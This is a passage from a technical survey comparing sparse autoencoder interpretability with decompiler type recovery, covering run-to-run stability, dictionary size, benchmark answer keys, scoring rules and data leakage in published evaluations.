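In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that SAE researchers should routinely check whether separate training runs agree. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions, with three of the features active at a time. To score a dictionary, they paired each latent with a feature and averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input, scored 0.97, while an SAE trained with the older sparsity penalty scored 0.63.

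The TopK SAE had exactly as many latents as features, which nobody can arrange for a language model. In another test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features. Its latents matched the true features well, at 0.95, but two training runs matched each other at only 0.77. With more latents than features, several directions could match the same feature, and the runs learned different ones. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that either run missed the true features.

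Even two runs with the same dictionary can activate different latents on the same data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct the data equally well with different latents. It also gives conditions that nearly rule this out: reconstruction error must be low, latents that occur together must have sufficiently distinct directions, and the combinations of latents must be varied enough.

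Nelson and colleagues' requirement for variety includes the assumption that two inputs can share any given latent and no others. A child feature that never occurs without its parent violates this assumption, because any two inputs that share the child also share the parent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the absorption example of "short" and "starts with S".

Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to meet their conditions better. They allowed negative strengths, added a penalty for overlapping directions, and used an encoder that computed its output in several refinement steps. On the simpler of two artificial datasets, these changes raised the overlap between the active latents of two runs from 11% to 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the overlap was 40% for the ordinary TopK SAE and 63% when negative strengths were allowed. The version with all three changes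 reached only 38%, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of training that version.

Other researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. For example, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result that also applies when the number of features is unknown, though it still assumes that sparse features generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines what the best dictionary looks like when the data were not generated that way. Whether sparse features generate a trained network's activations is part of what researchers are trying to find out.

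### How many latents return in another run

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their seed. It pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and counts a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions do too. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trains 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measures how often each latent of one SAE has a close match in the others.

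| Researchers | Language model and number of latents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, about 33,000 | latents shared by two runs | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | latents shared by two runs | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, about 16,000 | average similarity of paired latents | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, about 16,000 | average share of other runs with a match | about 75% |

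The figures look less contradictory given how each was measured. Paulo and Belrose count a pair with a similarity of 0.65 as zero, but the same pair raises Song and colleagues' average almost as much as a shared pair does. Paulo and Belrose also used larger dictionaries and found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

The studies disagree about which SAEs are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that the older sparsity penalty gave more overlap than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues chose the settings for each type of SAE that made its runs agree most.

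Comparing more runs doesn't quickly produce a match for every latent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one had no match in any of the others. Some of these had clear explanations. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A latent can therefore be interpretable and still not appear in another run.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that most latents returned either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). To compare their importance, the researchers removed latents of each kind, taking out four unstable ones for every stable one because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned a "substring", meaning a fragment of text,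 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Although the individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, together they covered much the same subspace, a region of activation space with fewer dimensions than the whole, so they were not just noise. Each run seemed to divide this region differently. Decompilation has a similar ambiguity when eight bytes are known to belong together but could be either a struct or an array. An interpretability tool could likewise report a subspace without choosing directions inside it, though this is only an inference from the comparison.

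### Larger dictionaries and smaller pieces

Even if every run agreed, researchers would still have to choose the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size gives a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones).

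Stitching is a test of completeness in which researchers move latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE now represents the same information twice, and the new latent can replace the old ones it resembles. Added latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

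An SAE with 1,536 latents trained on GPT-2 had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but an SAE with 768 latents had no similar latent. The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding new latents and swapping similar ones, and each kind of step improved the reconstruction on average. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and splitting their latents into narrower ones would not explain what they lacked.

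Larger SAEs had a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with colored shapes. With three colors and three shapes, six latents can describe every combination, but each input activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, each input activates only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favors a "blue square" latent over separate latents for "blue" and "square", even if color and shape are independent.

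To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

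This is good evidence that many latents have interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the network uses those parts separately. The meta-SAE was trained only on the latents' directions, not on how later layers use them, and those layers might treat "Einstein" as one unit. It also explained only 55% of the variance in those directions.

A decompiler can avoid this choice by printing a struct and its fields together. Programmers don't have to decide whether `Node` or its integer is the real unit, because `Node` contains the integer. Leask and colleagues' results might therefore be evidence of nested units rather than no units. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Until someone finds a better method, they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

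### A program that nobody wrote

Olah described the main difference between the two fields in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Programmers start with goals, write source code and compile it into a binary. Training turns a goal into network parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

A decompiler sometimes can't determine whether a value was a pointer or an integer, but the programmer wrote one or the other, and anyone with the source code can check which. Researchers have no equivalent source to check when two SAEs divide a network's activations differently. They may lack the evidence to choose between the two divisions, or there may be no fact about which is correct.

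Some researchers still expect networks to have true features or mechanisms. Olah compares a network's parameters to a program binary, which implies that there is something definite to reverse engineer. Nelson and colleagues add that if a true mechanism exists, two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms can't both be right. The latents that reappear in nearly every run and carry most of the signal also fit this view.

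Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite conclusion from their results. They suggest treating an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other research supports such doubts, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same model behavior.

The loop and the multiplication in Bosamiya and colleagues' last pair show how both sides could be partly right. Both are valid source code for the same binary, but the processor never runs the loop, so only the multiplication describes what the machine does. Two SAE dictionaries might also be alternative descriptions of one computation. They conflict only if they lead to different predictions, for example about how the output changes when researchers remove part of an activation. Such experiments can rule out a dictionary without any source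 code, but they can't distinguish two dictionaries that always make the same predictions.

Agreement between runs also can't show that a dictionary is the true one. In the parent-and-child example, the merged dictionary has a lower loss than the true one, so every run could converge on the same wrong dictionary.

Whether units that capture behavior are enough depends on what researchers want to do with them. To explain one output or steer a model, they may need only a few latents whose effects they have tested. Some researchers hope for a complete list of features that would let them check that a model never lies. A useful but incomplete decomposition can't show this, because the features it misses might be involved in lying.

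Song and colleagues argue that stability matters even for modest goals. If the latents change with every run, researchers must relabel them each time, and any larger mechanism described in terms of those latents becomes hard to confirm. Critics worry that demanding stability too early would discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is useful for exploring, but want stability measured before anyone bases a safety claim on that run.

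Type reconstruction does not try to recover the original source, but it still requires types that fit all of the code's observed behavior. Researchers decomposing a network's activations could likewise give up on finding a single true dictionary but still require units that correctly predict what happens when those units are changed. This requirement is stricter than reconstructing activations, which is all that a standard SAE learns to do.

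## Scoring recovered units against a known answer

Bosamiya and colleagues argue that a binary has no single correct set of types, but they still had to measure whether TRex improves on other tools. Like most decompiler researchers, they compared its output with the types in the source code. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose to make this comparison. Interpretability researchers have to make many of the same choices when they plant known features in artificial data and check whether an SAE finds them.

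### The standard decompiler test

The usual test is to run a tool on a stripped binary and compare the types it recovers with the original debug information, which serves as the answer key. Bosamiya and colleagues did this for about 169,000 variables in 108 coreutils programs and 17 programs from SPEC CPU 2006, a collection for measuring processor speed. They left out all ten Fortran programs in the SPEC collection, which had no usable answer key because their debug information listed either no variables or nonsensical ones.

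### What counts as a correct type

The strictest rule accepts a type only if it matches the source type exactly, apart from names. Under this rule, Ghidra's F1 score on coreutils was 0.16 and TRex's was 0.35.

Looser matching rules can give much higher scores. OSPREY's scoring apparently treated all four-byte basic types as the same. When Bosamiya and colleagues required exact matches, Ghidra's F1 score on OSPREY's test programs was about a tenth of the figure in the OSPREY paper. The decompiler and the programs were the same, so the scoring rule probably explains most of the gap.

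*Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers* (Soni, Dutcher and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule between these two. It ignores whether an integer is signed and translates each decompiler's own type names into standard C types. Ghidra's `undefined8`, which means "eight bytes of unknown type", becomes a `long long`, so Ghidra can get credit for an integer that it never recognized as one. Bosamiya and colleagues included a trivial baseline that prints a type like `undefined8` for every variable, which scores zero under exact matching.

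### Partial credit

Exact matching treats all mistakes alike. If the source type is a pointer to a `float`, then a pointer to an `int` and a plain `char` are equally wrong, although the pointer at least tells an analyst that the value is an address. Bosamiya and colleagues therefore designed a graded score, based on which mistakes had frustrated them most in their own reverse engineering. It asks a series of questions in order of importance:

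$$\text{score} = p_1\,(1 + p_2\,(1 + p_3\,(1 + \dots)))$$

Each $p$ is 1 if the guess and the source type agree on that question and 0 if they don't. The score is therefore the number of agreements before the first disagreement. The questions are whether there is a type at all, whether it is a pointer, how many levels of pointer it has, whether it is a struct, which basic type it is if the sign is ignored, and which basic type it is with the sign included. Suppose the source type is `uint64_t`, an unsigned 64-bit integer:

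| Guess | First disagreement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| `char *` | pointer or not | 1 |
| a struct | struct or not | 3 |
| `double` | basic type | 4 |
| `int64_t` | sign | 5 |
| `uint64_t` | none | 6 |

When both types are pointers, the scoring continues with the types they point to, so the total can be higher than 6. The mean scores were:

| Tool | Coreutils | SPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | 2.583 | 2.710 |
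| Ghidra | 3.019 | 3.321 |
| TRex | 3.745 | 3.940 |

The baseline scores well above zero because "not a pointer" and "not a struct" are often right, so it makes more sense to measure the other tools by how much they improve on it. On coreutils, Ghidra improves on the baseline by 0.44 points and TRex by 1.16, or about 2.7 times as much.

Another analyst might rank the mistakes differently, but when Bosamiya and colleagues put the questions into five other random orders, the ranking of the tools stayed the same. The gaps between the tools' mean scores are harder to interpret, because the step from 1 to 2 points may matter far more to an analyst than the step from 5 to 6, and a mean doesn't show which steps a tool gained.

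### Which variables count

A tool may give no answer for some variables. OSPREY's developers shared their output for coreutils, but it covered only about 32% of the variables in the answer key. It left out every variable kept in a register, including all function parameters. Counting the missing variables as wrong put OSPREY below the trivial baseline, and excluding them would have skewed the results, so Bosamiya and colleagues gave up on a numerical comparison.

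Soni and colleagues restricted their benchmark to variables on the stack, which they could identify by offset. They compiled 170 C programs from Nixpkgs, a large software collection, and kept those under 800 KB that every tool could process. This left 94 programs compiled without optimization and 106 compiled with it.

Even on the stack, it isn't always clear what a decompiler should report. One program writes the result of a text comparison to the stack and immediately reads it back, but Binary Ninja's output shows only a variable in a register. Soni and colleagues consider this a mistake, because someone looking for exploitable bugs needs to know which memory the code touches. A reader who only wants to follow the program's logic might prefer the shorter output.

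### Whether the tool has to find the variables

In TRex's test, every tool receives the location and size of each variable and only has to supply the type. Soni and colleagues made the decompilers find the variables too. These are their results for the 28,564 stack variables in the unoptimized programs:

| Decompiler | Found | Found and typed correctly | Correct types among those found |
|---|---|---|---|
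| Hex-Rays | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| angr | 54% | 29% | 54% |
| Ghidra | 31% | 22% | 70% |
| Retypd | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| Binary Ninja | 31% | 19% | 60% |

Hex-Rays is far ahead of Ghidra overall, but the two are about equally good at typing the variables they find. Most of the difference comes from finding variables, which a test like TRex's would not measure. The last column isn't quite a fair comparison, since Ghidra may have found mostly the easier variables. The Retypd entry is for a public plugin, which may not match the published method.

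Aggregates were harder to recover. Hex-Rays got both the element type and the length right for 9% of arrays. For another 34%, it got the element type right but the length wrong. Without partial credit, these would count as complete failures.

For structs, Soni and colleagues counted only named types that the decompiler recognized, such as the standard library's `FILE`. Hex-Rays identified 20%, compared with 3% for angr and 5% for Retypd. However, only angr and Retypd could work out the layout of an unfamiliar struct from the code, and the benchmark gave no credit for this. TRex's developers would consider such a layout one of the most useful results a tool can produce.

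### Testing the same programs with more optimization

Researchers can make the test harder by compiling the same source code with more optimization. Bosamiya and colleagues did this with coreutils at the four standard levels of the GCC compiler. These mean scores come from a separate experiment, so they don't match the main results exactly:

| Optimization level | TRex | Ghidra |
|---|---|---|
| `-O0` (none) | 3.499 | 2.992 |
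| `-O1` | 3.292 | 2.236 |
| `-O2` | 3.374 | 2.174 |
| `-O3` (most) | 3.530 | 2.190 |

Ghidra's score drops sharply with any compiler optimization, while TRex's hardly changes. Bosamiya and colleagues suggest this is because optimization preserves a program's behavior, which is what TRex's structural types describe. They didn't test this explanation separately.

Soni and colleagues report that the share of variables Hex-Rays found and typed correctly rose from 36% at `-O0` to 50% at `-O2`, but the two percentages describe very different sets of variables. The answer key shrank from 28,564 variables to 3,492, even though it covered slightly more programs at `-O2`. An optimizing compiler removes many simple variables or keeps them in registers, which this benchmark ignores. The share of variables from functions that use structs or arrays therefore rose from 30% to 62%.

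Hex-Rays' precision fell from 54% to 22% over the same step, because 61% of the variables it reported at `-O2` were not in the answer key. Some of these may have been real storage that didn't correspond to a source variable. For example, a function often saves a register's old contents on the stack, and debug information has no entry for that.

### Networks compiled from known programs

For neural networks, the nearest equivalent of compiling with debug information is Tracr, the RASP compiler that Thurnherr and Riesen used to train their network decompiler. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built it partly so that interpretability methods could be tested against a known answer.

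One program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x", and the transformer compiled from it has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve coordinates hold the input, one indicates whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the fraction. A researcher can check a method's description of any coordinate against this list.

Since this layout is unrealistically tidy, Lindner and colleagues also trained a single matrix to compress the stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all the other weights fixed. The "x" program worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Compressing to 8 dimensions made some variables overlap, as in superposition, and dropped the tokens that the program didn't need, such as "a" and "b".

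Compression can also invalidate the answer key. A compressed version of a sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The original network had a separate coordinate for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. A method that correctly described the new encoding would score lower against the old key. Ordinary compilers have a similar problem when they optimize, but they try to update the debug information to match.

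Researchers also need many test programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers in *TracrBench*. They had hoped to generate the programs automatically, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so they wrote the rest by hand.

### Training a network to follow a known program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known computation in known components. They are meant to resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than Tracr's networks do, since most weights in Tracr's networks are zero. Most of the computations came from Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench.

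The training swaps activations between inputs. Suppose the program calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, and one component is meant to detect them. On the input `xac`, the answer at the last token is 1/3. If we replace that component's activations with those from `aac`, which contains no "x", the answer should become 0. Training penalizes the network if its output doesn't change as the program's would.

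This isn't enough, because components that should play no part may still help produce the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of those components and penalized any change in the output. They trained until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation example.

The resulting weights had a distribution close to that of normally trained networks. The researchers then used the networks to compare methods for discovering circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them, while subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off. ACDC clearly performed better. The two methods had shown no significant difference in earlier tests, which were scored mostly against circuits that people had worked out by hand.

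The special training may have affected this result. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them to perfection, which would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The answer key may also be imperfect, since some components outside the known circuit affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them. However, many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

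InterpBench's answer key specifies which attention heads and MLP layers take part, but not which directions inside them represent a feature. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each network performs only one small task and has too few features for a meaningful result.

### Planting features in artificial activations

Researchers can get enough features for an SAE by generating activations directly, without a network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature was a random direction, and each activation was the sum of about 20 active features with varying strengths. The paper favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time.

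They compared four designs. TopK and JumpReLU appeared earlier. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a whole batch, so the number kept can vary between inputs. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, using larger and larger parts of its dictionary, which favors placing general features first.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and the other three SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The three SAEs that did poorly still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. The data must have contained enough information to find the features, since TopK found them. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input allows fewer alternative solutions.

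An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without learning the right features. Even 20 random directions span a fifth of a 100-dimensional space, and the SAE can use a different 20 of its 3,200 directions for each input.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 1 in 16 inputs and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

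The 7–9% sounds worse than it is for explaining typical activations. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of features accounts for this share of all feature activity:

$$S(q) = \frac{1 - 10^{-4.3q}}{1 - 10^{-4.3}}$$

The most common 7% of features account for about 50% of the activity, the most common 9% for about 59%, and the most common 43% for almost 99%. If TopK had found exactly those 43%, it would have missed over half of the dictionary but hardly any of the activity. Whether to measure the share of features or the share of activity depends on the purpose. Someone searching for a rare but dangerous behavior would care about the features that TopK missed.

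### SynthSAEBench: features with parents and children

The features in that experiment were independent, so they couldn't produce absorption, which depends on one feature occurring only when another does. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger test that includes such relationships. The test has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time, and some features also tend to occur together.

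The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, which has four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. This makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. A child can be active only when its parent is, and its strength rises and falls with its parent's. Only one child of each parent can be active at a time, just as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.

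The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because researchers assume that this is also true of SAEs for language models. Two measures show how well it has recovered the features:

- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** compares directions. It is the average similarity of paired latents and features that Song and colleagues used in their tests on artificial data.
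- **F1** compares activity. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matches best, and checks whether the two are active on the same inputs.

Suppose a feature is active on 100 inputs, and its latent is active on 80 inputs, 60 of them correct. The precision is 60/80, or 75%, and the recall is 60/100, or 60%. The F1 score is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

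The latent could have this score even if its direction were exactly right. A latent that misses some examples because of absorption would do better on MCC than on F1.

The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. This doesn't prove that a method without labels could match the classifiers.

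Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same number of features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its MCC and F1 scores fell. It seemed to exploit the overlap between features instead of finding the features themselves.

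Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. For each true feature, they measured its cosine similarity to the closest latent, then averaged the results. With 20 active latents, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included plain TopK, and the two teams used different training settings and measures. Researchers therefore can't assume a ranking will hold for other training settings, even with the same planted features.

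*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) added artificial SAEs at both ends of the scale. One is a perfect SAE that contains the 4,096 most common features and activates exactly when they do, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. The others have random weights or shuffled directions. Like the trivial baseline in TRex's test, these SAEs make the scores in between easier to interpret.

### How realistic are these tests?

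Human labels can also serve as the known answer. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents from image models with labels that people had given the images, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They let several latents jointly match one label, since SAEs often split a concept across latents. They also subtracted the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance.

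| Answer key | Origin of the structure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Debug information | a programmer's source code | omits what the compiler removed |
| Tracr | a program translated directly into weights | no training or natural superposition |
| InterpBench | training that enforces a known program | one small task per network |
| Planted features | random directions with chosen statistics | assumes sparse, linear features |
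| Human labels | what people see in the images | the network may not use these concepts |

Decompiler tests are the most realistic of these because the binaries come from real programs and ordinary compilers, but they still leave out some of the difficulty. Neither test included malware, and Soni and colleagues had the compiler keep `ebp`, or its 64-bit equivalent, as a fixed reference point even in optimized programs because they couldn't match variables reliably without it.

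A deeper problem with planted features is that the artificial data is built on the same assumption as SAEs, that activations are sums of a few directions. A high score shows that an SAE can find such directions when they exist, but not that language models contain them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and present their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions are true is unlikely to succeed when they may not be. Lindner and colleagues similarly call tests on compiled networks a "minimum bar".

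Failure on an artificial problem is strong evidence about the real one only if the artificial problem is no harder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would be harder, because their features were independent. But their features were also very crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.36 to its closest neighbor. In SynthSAEBench the average is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would produce the same average in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. So the 7–9% result is good evidence that reconstruction can be misleading, but weak evidence about how many features SAEs recover from language models.

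### What SAE researchers could borrow

Cosine similarity already gives partial credit, but it puts every kind of mistake on one scale. With a graded score like TRex's, researchers could check separately, in order, whether some latent responds to the feature, stays inactive otherwise, has the right direction, and changes the output as expected when removed. This is only an inference from the comparison. Researchers would have to choose the order, and they could test whether other orders change the ranking, as Bosamiya and colleagues did. The last check needs a network such as InterpBench's, since artificial activations have no later layers to affect.

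Klotz and colleagues independently developed a similar test for images. They made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on this test, so a single combined score could have hidden the problem.

Researchers in both fields have also independently reported results by difficulty. Soni and colleagues scored functions with structs and arrays separately from simpler ones, and Korznikov and colleagues plotted recovery against how common each feature was. SynthSAEBench would also allow separate scores for each level of its feature hierarchy. An average over all features might not show that an SAE had found the parents but not their children, or the reverse.

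The closest existing parallel to compiler optimization as a stress test is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, which packed features into fewer dimensions. Compressing a Tracr network would be closer, because the program stays the same while its representation gets harder to read. Nobody appears to have used compressed Tracr networks to compare SAEs. Researchers would first have to check that the compressed network still uses the encoding in the answer key, because the one for the sorting program did not.

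They would also have to watch for changes in the answer key, such as the drop from 28,564 variables to 3,492. A method shouldn't lose points for missing an unneeded variable that compression removed. But if the removed variables were hard to recover, the average score could rise without any improvement in the method. Scoring only the variables that survive every level of compression would avoid this.

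## Baselines, data leakage and noise in evaluations

A high score can come from something other than the skill a test is meant to measure. A learned decompiler tool may have memorized the functions in its test set, and an SAE benchmark may give an SAE with nearly random directions almost the same score as a normally trained one. Researchers in both fields have rechecked published results for such problems.

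### The same functions in training and test sets

Programs share a lot of code because developers copy library functions into their own projects and GitHub holds many copies of popular projects. If researchers split a collection of programs at random, the same function will often end up in both the training set and the test set.

Pal, Bajaj and colleagues found in *Len or index or count, anything but v1* that 65.5% of DIRTY's test functions also appeared in the training data. For DIRE, an earlier system that predicts only variable names, the figure was 79.9%. The table combines that paper's name-recovery figures with DIRTY's type accuracy from *Revisiting Deep Learning for Variable Type Recovery* (Cao and Leach, 2023) and ReSym's type accuracy from Xie and colleagues.

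| System | What it predicts | All test functions | Unseen functions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | names | 74.3% | 35.3% |
| DIRTY | names | 66.4% | 36.9% |
| DIRTY | types | 73.9% | 54.3% |
| ReSym | types | 64.6% | 49.9% |

ReSym reached 89.5% accuracy on functions from its training data, most of which were shared library code, but little more than half that on unseen functions.

Duplicates are hard to keep out. In the list of projects behind DIRTY's data, 379 GitHub users had a repository called "linux". DIRE compared hashes, short fingerprints of a file's contents, to remove identical files. But the compiled files included debug information that recorded the source code's folder, so copies of the same code in different folders had different hashes.

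Analysts need name prediction mainly for code that nobody has seen before. Memorizing library functions has some value, since analysts encounter them in real programs, but Pal and colleagues point out that existing tools can already recognize common ones by their signatures.

### Removing the duplicates

Pal and colleagues built a dataset, VarCorpus, from the packages of a Linux distribution. They removed spaces, line breaks and decompiler comments from each decompiled function, hashed the rest, and kept one function for each hash. They then trained and tested their name predictor, VarBERT, on two splits of the data. The first split was by function, so different functions from the same program could appear in both the training and test sets. The second was by binary, so all the functions from a binary stayed in the same set.

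| VarBERT on Hex-Rays output | Split by function | Split by binary |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 54.0% | 44.8% |
| `-O2` | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| `-O3` | 56.0% | 40.7% |

Neither test contains exact duplicates, but the second is clearly harder because functions in one program tend to share vocabulary, and VarBERT cannot predict a name that appears only in the test binaries. The second column is therefore the better guide for an analyst working on an unfamiliar program.

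Even the figures in that column may be too high, because a hash catches only exact copies. Two versions of a library function that differ by one character both stay in the data. Pal and colleagues tried a tool that detects near-duplicates, but it also removed functions that differed only by a `*` or an `&`, a difference that can change what C code does.

On part of VarCorpus, DIRTY got 38.0% of variable names right and VarBERT got 50.7%. But DIRTY's score included credit for leaving names such as `v2` unchanged on variables that the decompiler had invented and no programmer had named. Without those variables, DIRTY's accuracy was 18.6%.

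*TYGR* (Zhu, Li et al., 2024) found even more duplication in StateFormer's data, where about 90% of functions were copies. Of its 337,608 functions from unoptimized 64-bit Intel programs, only 43,116 were distinct. Some of the copies came from successive versions of the same package. One package supplied 25 slightly different builds of a small tool called `addr2line`. The count of copies may be a little high, because the researchers ignored differences in constants that looked like addresses.

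Zhu and colleagues also objected that StateFormer assigns a type to every token of machine code, including `nop`, an instruction that does nothing. The correct answer for such a token is "no access", and predicting it raises the score without helping an analyst.

When Zhu and colleagues retrained StateFormer on their own deduplicated data, its average F1 score was 22.5%, compared with 63.3% for TYGR. Removing duplicates may not fully explain the low score, because StateFormer did better than TYGR when Li and colleagues later compared both systems with ByteTR on data from the same collection. In both studies, researchers with a new system of their own retrained the older ones, so their choices of settings and scoring rules may have mattered as much as the data.

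### Repeating DIRTY with another decompiler

DIRTY's developers trained it only on output from Hex-Rays. They considered Ghidra unsuitable because it often fails to connect debug information to the variables in its output. In one of Cao and Leach's examples, Ghidra lists the original variable `cpu_flags` but stores the value in a separate variable, `uVar1`, which has no debug information.

Cao and Leach retrained DIRTY on Ghidra's output. They labeled variables like `uVar1` "disappear" and had the model predict this label as if it were a type. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with Hex-Rays, but a breakdown shows that the similarity is partly coincidental.

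| Variables scored | Hex-Rays | Ghidra |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| All except "disappear" | 72.8% | 65.2% |
| Except "disappear", seen functions | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| Except "disappear", unseen functions | 52.8% | 53.2% |

The label "disappear" is fairly easy to predict, and it applied to 43% of the Ghidra test variables but only 9% of the Hex-Rays ones. Without it, Hex-Rays is well ahead in the second row, although Ghidra is slightly ahead in both of the rows below. The reason is the mix of seen and unseen functions. If a share $s$ of the variables comes from seen functions, then

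$$\text{overall accuracy} = s \times \text{accuracy on seen} + (1-s) \times \text{accuracy on unseen}$$

The figures in the table imply that $s$ was about 58% for Hex-Rays and 33% for Ghidra. The Hex-Rays version scored higher because more of its test set was familiar. The last row is the fairest comparison, and it supports Cao and Leach's conclusion that DIRTY's design works about equally well with either decompiler.

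### Tools that other researchers cannot run

Cao and Leach could do this only because DIRTY's developers gave them the original binaries, which were not public. Bosamiya and colleagues had more trouble when they looked for tools to compare with TRex. They found missing code, a reproduction of Retypd that failed on small examples, and incomplete results from OSPREY.

Zhu and colleagues also had to rely on OSPREY's shared results, so they could compare OSPREY with TYGR only on unoptimized coreutils programs. Because OSPREY predicts only a few broad types, they had to convert TYGR's predictions to those types, which hid any advantage TYGR had in predicting more specific ones. Having the code isn't always enough, since Pal and colleagues fixed several bugs in DIRECT, another name predictor, but still could not train a usable model with it.

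Published comparisons are less informative when tools are unavailable. The problems with DIRE, DIRTY and StateFormer are well documented partly because their developers released the data. Systems that nobody can inspect may have similar problems, and their published scores have had less scrutiny.

### SAEs with frozen parts

SAEs learn without labels, so they can't memorize an answer key. They might still score well without finding the right features, as happened in tests with planted features. To see whether this also happens with a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values:

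- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions are random and never change. The encoder, which decides when each latent is active, trains as usual.
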